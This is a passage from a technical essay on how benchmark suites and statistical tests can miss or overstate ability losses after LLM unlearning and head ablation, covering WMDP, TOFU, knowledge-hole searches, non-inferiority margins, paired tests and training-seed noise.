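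(1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where M is the number of configurations and β₀ the score with every head on. The last term penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. The method works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

Switching off the five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 78.5% to 37.8% on average. The drop had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across seeds. Over the same runs, the macro-average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) fell by only 1.0 point, so a suite of those four tests would have shown almost full retention despite the loss in mathematics.

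#### Head L1H31

The search also found a few heads that several abilities depend on. One is L1H31, the last head in the second layer (numbering starts at zero). The table compares it with L1H29, another head in the same layer. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | All heads on | L1H31 off | L1H29 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
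| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| BoolQ | 84.1 | 61.8 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| WMDP biology | 72.5 | 72.6 | 25.1 |

With attention head L1H31 switched off, the model loses 77.2 points on GSM8K, 68.3 on HumanEval and 47.8 on HellaSwag. Its BoolQ score is almost exactly what it would get by always answering "yes". MMLU falls by only 0.2 points, which is within item noise and no more than the average drop from switching off five heads at random. A researcher who ran only MMLU would therefore have missed this damage, though they would have seen the damage from switching off L1H29.

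Bair and colleagues do not explain why the MMLU score held steady. Scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP also barely changed, and all of these are multiple-choice tests with four lettered options. Perhaps the model can still connect a question to a letter but struggles with longer text. That cannot fully explain the results, since the model still finds rhymes as well as before and solves most of the MBPP problems it could solve with the head on. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems, so the gap between them shows that similar benchmarks can give very different results. With L1H29 off, the model answered HumanEval with rows of backticks, so a zero on that benchmark may also come from broken output, with the programming knowledge still in place.

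Other heads show the same pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off L0H23 lowers the HellaSwag score by 37.6 points and the MBPP score by 34.8, but the MMLU score by only 0.3. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off L0H31 lowers the MBPP score from 32.2% to zero, while the MMLU score rises by 0.4 points.

Switching off attention head L0H14 in Llama-3.2-3B lowers the WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about chance, and the other two parts of WMDP also fall to about chance. MMLU drops from 60.4% to 23.7%, so the loss extends beyond hazardous knowledge. GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag don't show this wider loss, as each falls by no more than 1.5 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that in small models such heads handle the multiple-choice format, whatever the subject. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they found no small set of heads that held much of the WMDP knowledge.

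These results do not show what an actual safeguard does to a model. Bair and colleagues were trying to locate abilities, so they looked for heads whose removal does harm, and their procedure does not protect other abilities. Unlearning methods may rarely cause this pattern of damage. The L1H31 result supports only the conclusion that other abilities can change while the MMLU score stays the same.

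The results do help in deciding which abilities a suite should cover. The study reports separate test scores for thirteen heads in the three Llama models, each switched off on its own. In every case, either HellaSwag or MMLU fell by at least six points, so these two tests together would have detected the damage from all thirteen. Yet neither score moved by more than a point when the five mathematics heads were off. Two tests in different formats can detect broad damage fairly well, but the loss of one particular ability may appear only in a test of that ability, so a developer needs a mathematics test to support a claim that a model kept its mathematics.

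### Searching for knowledge holes

Even a wide benchmark suite contains only questions written before the intervention. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead generated new questions for each unlearned model. They define a knowledge hole as a clear question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. Questions whose answers are in the forget set don't count, because unlearning is meant to remove those answers.

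They tested four methods. For RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They applied the other three, LLMU, NPO and gradient ascent with a KL penalty, to Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open chat model. For these three, they trained on a forget set of 50 harmful examples, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, until a grader found no harmful answers to the 50 requests.

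#### Generating and grading the questions

The first group of questions stays close to the removed topic. A language model picks key terms out of each forget text and writes a harmless question about each term. For example, a text about pipe bombs leads to a question about how builders and plumbers use pipes. A second model then discards unclear questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. This left 105 questions for RMU and 161 for the other methods. The unlearned model is not used to choose the questions.

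For the second group, which Ko and colleagues call latent knowledge, they trained a question writer by reinforcement learning. The writer, a Llama-2-7B model, rewrites a starting question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model assigns a reward J between 0 and 10. An invalid question earns 0. A valid question earns 10 if the answer is gibberish, and otherwise earns more the worse the answer is. The writer learns to maximize the average of

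J + λ₁N₁ + λ₂N₂ − βK + λ₃H,

where N₁ and N₂ reward questions that differ from one another in wording and in meaning, K measures how far the writer has moved from a reference model and H rewards unpredictable choices. The other symbols are fixed weights. Ko and colleagues collected the questions that earned a full 10 during this training, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates. They ended up with 75 questions for RMU and 300 or 350 for each of the other methods.

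GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, graded the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually means the answer is gibberish or breaks off. The table shows mean grades before and after unlearning, with the share of answers graded 1 afterwards in brackets.

| Method | Questions near the topic | Questions from the search | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 (45.7%) | 7.75 → 1.04 (98.7%) | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
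| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 (38.5%) | 5.88 → 1.13 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 7.26 → 2.26 (75.2%) | 6.10 → 1.13 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO | 7.26 → 3.66 (31.7%) | 6.22 → 1.19 (82.3%) | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

MMLU scores moved by at most 2.3 points, while between a third and three quarters of the answers to harmless questions near the topic became useless. Some other standard tests did show losses. LLMU lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench, and its score on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, fell from 79.9% to 69.2%. The contrast between standard test scores and answers to nearby questions was sharpest for RMU, which lost 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and little on MT-Bench. TruthfulQA scores rose for the other three methods, but these had used its questions as their retain set, so the rise is not evidence that they preserved anything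 else.

In many of the failures, the model doesn't produce coherent text. The gradient-ascent model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPO model got stuck on the numeral 1 when asked how to catch a butterfly. The models may still hold the relevant facts, so "knowledge hole" is a somewhat misleading name. The loss matters to users either way, though multiple-choice scores can hide it.

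The search was meant to reach topics far from the forget set, and for three of the methods it did, producing questions about cooking, history and folklore. For RMU, nearly all the questions were about viruses, vaccines and related research. The 98.7% figure therefore reflects damage close to the target, where the 2024 WMDP study had already found a large loss using MMLU's virology questions.

#### Would a search find failures in any model?

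A program rewarded for finding bad answers will tend to find some, so the high failure rates could be due more to the search than to unlearning. Ko and colleagues respond mainly by showing that the original models handled the same questions well, with at most 1% of their answers receiving a grade of 1. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also take images, and likewise counts a question only if the original model answers it correctly.

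This comparison shows that the questions are reasonable, but it treats the two models differently because the question writer was trained only against the unlearned one. Two other tests would be fairer, but Ko and colleagues report neither. One would run the same search on the original model and count the failures. The other would run it on a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, since any further training might leave weak spots.

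Their own results show why these controls matter. They ran the search on LLMU at three stages of training:

| Training step | Harmful answers | Near the topic | From the search | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

At step 400, the model still gave harmful answers to over half of the requests and did nearly as well as the original on questions near the topic. Yet the search found questions on which its mean grade was 1.71. Ko and colleagues conclude that even partial unlearning causes losses. The result would be equally likely if the search could find questions that make any fine-tuned model fail, and only a control could distinguish the two explanations.

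The questions near the topic are better evidence than a searched set because nobody selected them for failure. Their share of bad answers estimates how often the model fails on questions of that kind, while the share in a searched set mostly reflects how the set was made. The table also shows that the loss near the topic depends heavily on when training stops. Between steps 600 and 740, harmful answers fell from two out of 50 to none, and the mean grade near the topic fell by half. A developer who accepted those two harmful answers and stopped at step 600 would have reported a much smaller loss.

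Repeated runs make the size of the loss even less certain. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three intervention seeds, this time adjusting all the weights, and sampled three sets of answers from each model. The mean grade on questions near the topic fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05 after unlearning, so the spread was nearly as large as the drop. They report p = 0.016, which matches a test that treats all nine sets of answers as independent, although each model produced three of them. A test that counts only the three models gives a p-value of about 0.2 with the same mean and standard deviation. The grade on searched questions varied less, at 2.36 ± 0.38.

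Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes. They added questions from the search to the retain set, unlearned the original model again with LLMU and ran a new search. In each of three rounds, the new questions received a mean grade below 1.2. This may mean, as they argue, that closing some holes opens others, but a search that always succeeds would produce the same result.

### A composite of 24 tasks

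Adding tests to a suite does not help much if researchers publish only the average. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) removed 24 abilities from a small Llama model, one at a time. They trained a small set of added weights until the model gave right and wrong answers about equal probability, while penalizing changes in how it processed general text. After each removal, they measured the model's score on the target task and its average score across 24 tasks with about 50 questions each.

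When the target was reading comprehension, accuracy on it fell from 62.1% to 24.1%, and the composite fell from 0.497 to 0.426. The composite almost certainly includes the target, although Fu and colleagues describe it as an average over held-out tasks. Its starting value is 0.497 in all 24 experiments, and leaving out a different task each time would have changed that value.

Including the target task in the composite cannot explain the whole fall. One task in 24 can lower the composite by at most 1/24, or 0.042, even if its score goes from 100% to zero. The composite fell by 0.071, so the other 23 tasks must have lost at least three percentage points on average. If reading comprehension fell by the same 38 points within the composite, the others lost an average of almost six points. Some of those tasks may have lost far more, but the published table gives only the average.

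The composite can also miss a complete loss. When Fu and colleagues removed mathematical computation, accuracy on that task fell from 100% to zero, while the composite rose from 0.497 to 0.516. The composite has about 1,200 questions, which gives it a standard error of roughly 0.014. That rise is therefore within the noise from the choice of questions, though the fall after removing reading comprehension is too large to be. A composite meant to measure retention should exclude questions that test the ability being removed.

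### Questions that mix the removed and the retained

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested a forget set and a retain set. In the popular benchmarks among these, the two sets are largely unrelated, but a real question can belong to both. One example is whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, since the drug is a toxin that could also be used as a weapon.

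Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this overlap called BLUR, a name it shares with an unrelated unlearning method. Its simplest test joins two questions in one prompt. For example, a model that should have forgotten Harry Potter might be asked about those books and then about another fantasy series. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the second question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. They tested five methods on each of three datasets, and the joint prompt cut this score by half or more in all fifteen cases. For gradient ascent on the Harry Potter data, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14.

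It is unclear how much of this comes from unlearning, because the results do not include the original model's score on the joint prompts. In one printed example, the original model states Euler's theorem in different words when the question follows one about norovirus, so it would lose points too. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No) also tests forgetting and retention within a single prompt. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues) looks at overlap in the training documents, where some facts appear in both the forget set and the retain set. An unlearned model should keep those facts, because a model retrained without the forget set would still know them.

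Another test in BLUR has a better control. Hu and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term from the texts used to unlearn WMDP. In one algebra question, they replaced a wrong number with "Mpro", a viral enzyme. The right answer stays the same, and the new option should, if anything, be easier to rule out. Accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which suggests that the altered questions are not harder. For RMU, it fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. A single term in a wrong option seems to be enough to trigger RMU's disruption of the activations and make the model get an unrelated question wrong.

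## A thirteen-score table from a single unlearning run

A suite can cover many abilities without showing how much of each the model lost. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran eight benchmarks on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion weights, after removing invented facts from it. Of the thirteen resulting scores, eight rose and five fell, none by more than 3.7 points. Among the scores with standard errors, no difference was larger than 1.2 standard errors. Even so, most of the thirteen scores cannot support the conclusion that the model lost nothing.

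### TOFU and the contrastive method

The invented facts come from TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. A model can learn about these authors only from fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs, so researchers know exactly where that knowledge came from. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Tang and Khanna chose 20, which makes a forget set of 400 questions.

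TOFU has its own measure of retained ability, called model utility. It uses questions at three distances from the forget set: the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Each set gets three scores between 0 and 1, based on the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores:

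U = 9 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₉).

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest values. If eight scores are 0.70 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.29 and the plain mean is 0.63. A single large loss is therefore less likely to go unnoticed in model utility than in a macro-average. Scoring at three distances also shows how far the damage spreads. When Maini and colleagues unlearned ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B while also training on retained questions, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly at all. But all nine scores come from short factual questions, and none test code or mathematics.

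Tang and Khanna started from SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. They suspected that such methods stop a model from giving the removed answers but leave the knowledge in its activations, mixed up with knowledge it should keep. Their addition works on a late layer. It averages the activations for each forget question into one vector, then trains the model to bring that vector closer to the vector for a paraphrase of the same question and move it away from the vectors for retained questions. The full training objective is

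L = α · L_retain + γ · L_forget + λ · L_contrast,

where L_forget is the SimNPO term and λ sets the strength of the addition. In the main experiments on the 3B model, model utility was 0.610 with SimNPO alone and 0.665 with the contrastive term.

### Two unlearned models and no original

The table gives the thirteen general scores as percentages. Tang and Khanna report most differences as multiples of their standard errors, and the 95% intervals follow from those multiples.

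| Score | SimNPO | SimNPO with contrastive term | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 59.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 53.6 | 54.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 to +2.0 |
| HellaSwag, adjusted for answer length | 71.4 | 71.8 | +0.4 | −0.9 to +1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.3 | 44.8 | +1.5 | −2.6 to +5.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, adjusted for answer length | 44.2 | 46.5 | +2.3 | −1.7 to +6.3 |
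| TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.9 | +1.0 | −3.4 to +5.3 |
| GSM8K | 64.4 | 65.4 | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.6 |
| HumanEval | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.7 | −14.4 to +7.1 |
| MBPP | 44.8 | 44.2 | −0.6 | −6.8 to +5.6 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 48.2 | 48.6 | +0.4 | −5.6 to +6.3 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, loose | 57.5 | 55.5 | −2.0 | −7.9 to +3.9 |
| IFEval, single instructions, strict | 62.8 | 62.4 | −0.5 | not reported |
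| IFEval, single instructions, loose | 69.1 | 68.0 | −1.1 | not reported |

Both columns describe unlearned models. The table has no scores for the model before unlearning, so it can only show whether adding the contrastive term lowers scores further than SimNPO alone. If SimNPO had already lowered every score by ten points, the differences between the columns could be the same.

In another experiment in the same paper, Tang and Khanna unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP from Zephyr-7B, and this time they give the original model's MMLU score, 58.1%. SimNPO lowered it to 52.6%, and SimNPO with the contrastive term to 52.2%. The two unlearned models differ by 0.4 points, but both are more than five points below the original.

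The intervals cover only item noise. Tang and Khanna repeated the comparison with three seeds for their combined unlearning score and for an elicitation test, but each of the thirteen general scores has only one value per method.

Tang and Khanna also use these scores to support a narrower claim, that the contrastive term garbles answers only on the forget set. With the term at its usual strength, answers to the forget questions often turned into repetitive text, and an automatic detector's average score for how clean they were fell from 0.87 to 0.59. Scores on GSM8K and IFEval, which both require written answers, did not collapse, and this supports the claim for distant topics. However, none of the eight benchmarks includes questions about authors similar to the removed ones, where garbled text would be most likely to spread.

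### What "no significant change" leaves open

On HumanEval, the model with the contrastive term solved 68 of the 164 problems, while the model with SimNPO alone solved 74. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points. The drop of 3.7 points is 0.67 standard errors, which is far from significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from −14.4 to +7.1 points, so the result is compatible with a sizeable gain or with losing almost a third of the problems the SimNPO model solved.

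The MMLU difference isn't significant either, but its interval runs only from −0.8 to +1.4, so any loss in the overall score is probably small. Both results count as "no significant change", even though the evidence of retention is good for MMLU and there is almost none for the other benchmark. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with too little data.

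Unlearning researchers sometimes confuse the two. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that link images and text, treats a non-significant difference as the ideal outcome and as a sign that performance has been "perfectly preserved". Under that rule, a developer could get a better result by testing on fewer items. TOFU has a similar weakness in how it measures forgetting. Its forget quality score is the p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, and a high value counts as success. With few enough questions, the p-value would usually be high even for two clearly different models.

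Tang and Khanna are more careful. Eight scores rose and five fell, but they applied the same standard to gains and losses, concluded that ability was preserved rather than improved, and pointed out the HumanEval drop in the text. They were right not to claim an improvement. But to claim that ability was preserved, they need evidence that any loss is small.

### Testing against a margin

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one and only has to be about as effective. They run a non-inferiority trial. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, describe the key requirement: researchers specify a margin, and the lower end of the interval for the difference must lie above it. If *d* is the new score minus the old one and *m* is the largest acceptable loss, the test is

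d − z · SE > −m.

The value of *z* depends on how often researchers are willing to pass an intervention whose true loss equals the margin. A 95% interval has z = 1.96 and a 2.5% risk of this error, and a 90% interval has z = 1.645 and a 5% risk. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires the 95% interval and sets a two-point margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the 90% interval.

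An equivalence test also requires the upper end of the interval to lie below +m. According to *Through the looking glass*, a primer on non-inferiority, researchers use such tests to show that a generic drug matches the original. A developer who wants to show retention usually doesn't mind if scores rise, so the one-sided test is enough.

A small, noisy benchmark widens the interval and makes retention harder to establish, so the burden of proof is the reverse of the usual one.

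Tang and Khanna set no margin, so this example uses two points. Of the eleven scores with intervals, only four would pass at the 95% level: MMLU, both HellaSwag scores and the length-adjusted ARC-Challenge score. Four of the seven scores that fail went up, including GSM8K. A failure means only that the test can't rule out a loss of two points, not that the model lost the ability. ARC-Challenge passes under one marking rule and fails under the other, so researchers need to choose both the rule and the margin before they see the results.

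#### How many problems it takes

Suppose that an intervention costs no coding ability at all. The measured difference is then equally likely to fall on either side of zero, and the intervention has a 50% chance of passing if the margin is exactly z standard errors wide. With both scores near *p* and *n* problems, the unpaired standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting z · SE = m gives

n = 2p(1 − p) · (z/m)².

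For scores near 45%, a two-point margin and the 90% interval, the required number of problems is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 × (1.645/0.02)², or about 3,300. That is twenty times the size of HumanEval, and a harmless intervention would still fail the test half the time. The 95% interval raises the number to about 4,750. For an 80% chance of passing, researchers add 0.84 to z, which raises the number for the 90% interval to about 7,650. Halving the margin multiplies all of these numbers by four.

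On HumanEval itself, a model would have to gain almost nine points under the 95% rule to show that it had not lost two.

A small measured change can still fail an equivalence test. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared text from models unlearned with NPO against text from the original models, using scores from 0 to 1 and an equivalence margin of 0.1. No comparison on the retain set passed, although one score had moved only from 1.0 to 0.979. By contrast, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but every gap was at most 4.8 points and passed with a margin of ten.

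The conclusion depends on the choice of margin. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for comparing translations of a puzzle, but it would allow a coding score to fall from 45% to 35%, a loss of over a fifth of the solved problems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends tying the margin to a practical requirement. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin and reports the tightest one that its data support. For losses in the thirteen-score table, that margin is the lower end of each interval without the minus sign, which gives 0.8 points for MMLU, 6.8 for MBPP and 14.4 for HumanEval. Readers can then decide whether those losses would be acceptable.

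### Comparing the models problem by problem

The calculation so far treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact both attempted the same 164 problems, and an easy problem for one is usually easy for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each problem separately. Let *b* be the number of problems that only the old model solved and *c* the number that only the new model solved. The difference in score is d = (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

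SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²)/n ).

Problems that both models solved, or both failed, drop out of the calculation. What matters is how many answers flipped between right and wrong.

Tang and Khanna give only the totals, so the flips behind the HumanEval result are unknown. Suppose that the net loss of six problems came from ten lost and four gained. The standard error is then √((14/164 − 0.0366²)/164), or 2.3 points instead of 5.5. Other combinations with the same net loss give quite different answers:

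| Problems lost | Problems gained | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 | −6.5 to −0.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.3 | −8.1 to +0.8 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 24 | 4.5 | −12.4 to +5.1 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which assumes that if neither model is better, each flipped problem is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as ten to four happens 18% of the time, but six losses and no gains would count as a significant drop. The published scores don't show which of the three situations occurred, but the coding result still fails a two-point margin in all of them.

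The unpaired formula would be right only if the two models disagreed on about 81 of the 164 problems, as they would if their successes were independent. That is implausible for two models made from the same starting weights. The table also gives some evidence, though weak with so few scores, that the unpaired standard errors are too large. If they were correct and nothing had changed, the eleven differences would average about 0.8 standard errors in size, but they average 0.6.

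Paired tests have been used for longer in research on compression, which makes models cheaper to run, often by storing numbers less precisely. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large for a model that scores around 50% and has 10% of its answers flipped. Pairing let them detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight Llama model over about 20,000 questions. When they reran an unchanged model with the same command, rounding errors flipped 1.3% of its answers. A few flips are therefore normal, and the sign of damage is that more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

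Two models can also get the same score while answering many questions differently. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. None of sixteen published claims that compression had left quality essentially unchanged stated in advance what margin of difference would count as unchanged.

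Pairing also reduces the number of problems needed. If *f* is the share of answers that flip, the number needed is n = f · (z/m)². With ten losses and four gains, f is 8.5%, and a harmless intervention needs about 580 problems instead of 3,300 for a 50% chance of passing the two-point test, or about 1,320 instead of 7,650 for an 80% chance. HumanEval alone is still too small, but HumanEval and MBPP together have 664 problems, which is enough for a 50% chance if MBPP answers flip at a similar rate.

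Singh estimates how many questions are needed for several benchmarks, such as 2,164 for MMLU with a two-point margin. He says these numbers give an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test when the true difference is zero. But the formula accounts for only one of that test's two limits, so the chance is closer to 60%, though 80% is correct for a non-inferiority test. The flip rates come from compressed models, and unlearning may change more answers, so developers would need to measure the rate on their own models.

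### Thirteen chances of a false alarm

A suite with many scores creates another difficulty. Each test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of flagging a difference where there is none. Over thirteen independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49.

A single significant change in such a table would therefore be weak evidence of either damage or improvement.

The thirteen scores are not independent, however. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag each appear twice, with the same questions marked in two ways. IFEval appears four times, because Tang and Khanna score it by whole prompt and by single instruction, each both strictly and loosely. If a model happens to do worse on a few IFEval prompts, all four scores tend to fall. If each benchmark counted only once, the chance of a false alarm would be 34%, so the true figure is probably between 34% and 49%.

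Eight scores rose and five fell, but counted by benchmark, five rose, two fell and IFEval was mixed. The two that fell are the coding tests. Across both, the model solved nine fewer problems out of 664, a drop of 1.4 points. That is about half an unpaired standard error, so it is weak evidence of a selective loss.

Researchers usually limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with thirteen tests a difference has to reach about 2.9 standard errors. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value and gradually looser thresholds to the rest. *evalci* applies either Holm's method or one that limits the share of false alarms among the reported findings, and it corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher chooses not to report. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, corrects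 its forget tests and retain tests separately because they address different questions.

These corrections can hide what a model lost. With thirteen tests and unpaired errors, the HumanEval score would have to fall by about 16 points before the drop counted as significant. A developer could therefore report "no significant losses after correction" even after a large drop.

Kübler and colleagues propose ways to test a suite as a whole. Their pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks. It works best when damage is widespread, but it gives small benchmarks such as HumanEval little weight. Their max-drop test finds the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, then simulates how large the worst drop in the suite would be by chance. It did best in their simulations when scores had dropped on only one benchmark, so it suits the selective losses that unlearning can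 cause.

Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if every test must pass before the model is said to have kept every ability. If the model has lost one ability by more than the margin, that claim can be accepted only if the test for that ability passes by mistake. With 95% intervals, the chance of this is at most 2.5%, however many other tests there are. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) follows the same logic when it requires an improvement on two measures and judges the pair by the weaker result. Requiring every test to pass also means that harmless interventions often fail. With eight independent benchmarks, each large enough to give an 80% chance of passing, a model that had lost nothing would pass all eight only 17% of the time.

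## How much benchmark scores move when the same model is trained again

A difference in scores between two single runs, like those Tang and Khanna compared, can come from the intervention or from chance in training. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how much scores vary when they repeat the same training with a new seed, without removing anything.

### Ten models trained from scratch

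Madaan and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind in 2024. They trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the seed for the initial weights. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 GPUs, or about 15,000 GPU-hours, so few researchers have repeated the experiment.

The researchers saved 21 checkpoints of every model and ran 13 benchmarks on each checkpoint. For each benchmark score, they took the standard deviation across the ten models at each checkpoint, then averaged it over the 21 checkpoints. The table shows this seed noise in percentage points for ten of the benchmark scores, along with the item standard error, which is the study's 95% interval divided by 1.96. SIQA asks about social situations, and MATH consists of competition problems.

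| Family | Benchmark | Mean final score | Seed standard deviation | Item standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Commonsense | PIQA | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Commonsense | SIQA | 46.7 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| Closed-book knowledge | TriviaQA | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Closed-book knowledge | Natural Questions | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Substitute for closed-book | MMLU | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
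| Substitute for closed-book | MMLU without listed options | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Code | HumanEval | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation of seed noise with 1.96 item standard errors. Compared with one item standard error, seed noise is about half as large or less on the commonsense tests, about the same on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and GSM8K, and larger on MATH and the standard version of MMLU. The item standard error is therefore not a safe upper limit for seed noise.

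It would be an upper limit if a new seed changed the answer to each question independently. Let pᵢ be the chance that a newly trained model answers question *i* correctly, and let *p* be the average of these chances over *n* questions. The seed variance of the score would then be

(1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ p(1 − p)/n,

and the right-hand side is the squared item standard error. Seed noise clearly above that limit means that a seed pushes many answers in the same direction, so that one model really is better at the test than another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern on Natural Questions. Pairs of models that differed only in training seed had significantly different scores more often than item noise would predict. On HellaSwag, they did so less often.

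The table omits WinoGrande and has no reading test, such as BoolQ or LAMBADA, which limits its use for judging retention. The ten models scored at chance on the standard MMLU and close to zero on both mathematics tests. Madaan and colleagues saw little change in seed noise as scores rose during training, and suggest that their estimates may hold for models trained longer. That is less certain for tests that started near zero, because a score can vary more as it approaches 50%. On HumanEval, the standard deviation was 1.75 at the final checkpoint, compared with an average of 1.11 over the whole of training.

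Small tests are much noisier. Seed noise was 2.15 points on COPA, a commonsense test with 100 questions. When Madaan and colleagues replaced HellaSwag with 100 questions chosen to represent it, seed noise rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. Shortening a suite to save computing time makes small changes much harder to detect.

#### Other designs and sizes

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, changed the data order as well as the initial weights. They trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Scores were mostly consistent, but two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. An average seed noise figure gives little warning of such runs.

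Models with similar scores also gave quite different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where *a* is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and *e* is the share expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models use every option equally often, that corresponds to agreement on 62.5% of questions. With no intervention at all, two models trained on the same data can therefore disagree on over a third of the answers, so comparing models question by question removes less noise when they come from different training seeds.

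*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order stayed the same. HellaSwag was again among the steadier tests.

Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same seed to train the model with and without the change. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does this to test a new first stage of training, using three seeds and models with three billion weights. The new stage improved scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA with every seed. On BLiMP, a grammar test, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either a gain or a loss.

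### Continuous scores

Accuracy can exaggerate small changes in a model. If the probability of the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score for that question jumps from 0 to 1. A continuous score, such as the probability itself, rises by only 0.02. When averaged over a benchmark, continuous scores usually vary less between seeds than accuracy does.

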